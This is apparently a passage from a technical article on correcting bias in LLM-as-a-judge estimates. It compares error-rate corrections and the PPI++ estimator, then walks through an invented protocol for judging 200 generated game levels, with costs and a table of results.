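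| | GPT-5's work | Rival's work |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judged rate | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Corrected with the rival's error rates | 87.8% | 80% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 80% | 80% |

Using one set of error rates for both models turns a false lead of 7.2 points into one of 7.8. Separate rates remove it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. It was this wide because the correction depends on the judge telling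 right answers from wrong ones, and the judge could barely do that for Gemma.

A newer method, called PPI++, copes better with weak judges. It starts from the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate in the batch − judged rate in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is the rate people found in the sample. In Fiedler's biology case, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 4.8. The method also needs separate labels for each generator.

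### A protocol for 200 levels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a generator produces a level that players can finish and that fits its story. The numbers below are invented.

1. A path search tests all 200 levels, using lists of objectives and walkable tiles that a person has checked. It passes 164, and the other 36 are out.
2. A program deletes comments and model names and redraws the 164 maps with one set of symbols. Every judgment takes place in a fresh conversation.
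3. The developer picks two judges from different families, neither of them the generator's. Both must first catch planted faults, such as a missing sorceress, in a few test levels.
4. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question: "Does this map contain every place and character that the hero's objectives require?" It answers under two equivalent wordings, twice each. That makes eight verdicts per level, or 1,312 in all, and a level passes if at least five are "yes".
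5. Two people label a random sample of 80 of the 164 levels without seeing the verdicts, and a third settles any disagreements.

The developer fixes the wordings and the pass rule before looking at the labels. Otherwise, they could choose whichever version happens to fit the sample.

The verdicts would cost about $26 at the roughly two cents per score that Yang and colleagues paid. The first two people's labels would cost $200, assuming three minutes per label and $25 an hour.

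| Figure to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Playable levels | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Playable levels that the judges passed | 136 of 164 (83%) |
| Same verdict when the prompt was repeated | 97% |
| Same verdict under both wordings | 93% |
| Same verdict from both judges | 86% |
| Good levels passed, in the labelled sample | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Bad levels passed, in the labelled sample | 8 of 20 (40%; 95% interval 22% to 61%) |
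| Playable levels that fit their story, corrected | 76% (68% to 85%) |
| Levels that are playable and fit their story | 62% (54% to 71%) |

The report should also name the judges and their versions, print both prompts and state which correction the developer used.

The 76% comes from PPI++. People found that 60 of the 80 sample levels (75%) fit their stories, and the judges passed 65 of the 80 (81.25%). In this case the best weight is

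λ = (0.75 × 0.25 × (0.95 − 0.40)) / (0.8125 × 0.1875) ≈ 0.68

so the estimate is 0.75 + 0.68 × (0.829 − 0.8125), or about 76%. Without any correction, the developer would have reported that 136 of 200 levels (68%) were playable and fit their stories, instead of 62%.

The 1978 formula gives a similar estimate of 78% for the playable levels, but its interval runs from about 61% to 94%. The 80 labels alone give 75%, with an interval from 66% to 84%, so the judges' 1,312 verdicts barely improve on them. Even if the judges read unlimited further levels, their verdicts would help no more than about 47 extra labels would.

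The judges are more useful for choosing which levels to keep. In the sample, 25% of the playable levels did not fit their stories, compared with 8 of the 65 (12%) that the judges passed. Keeping only those 65 roughly halves the share of levels that don't fit and discards 3 of the 60 that do.

To compare this generator with another, the developer would need a second labelled sample of about the same size, drawn from the other generator's levels.
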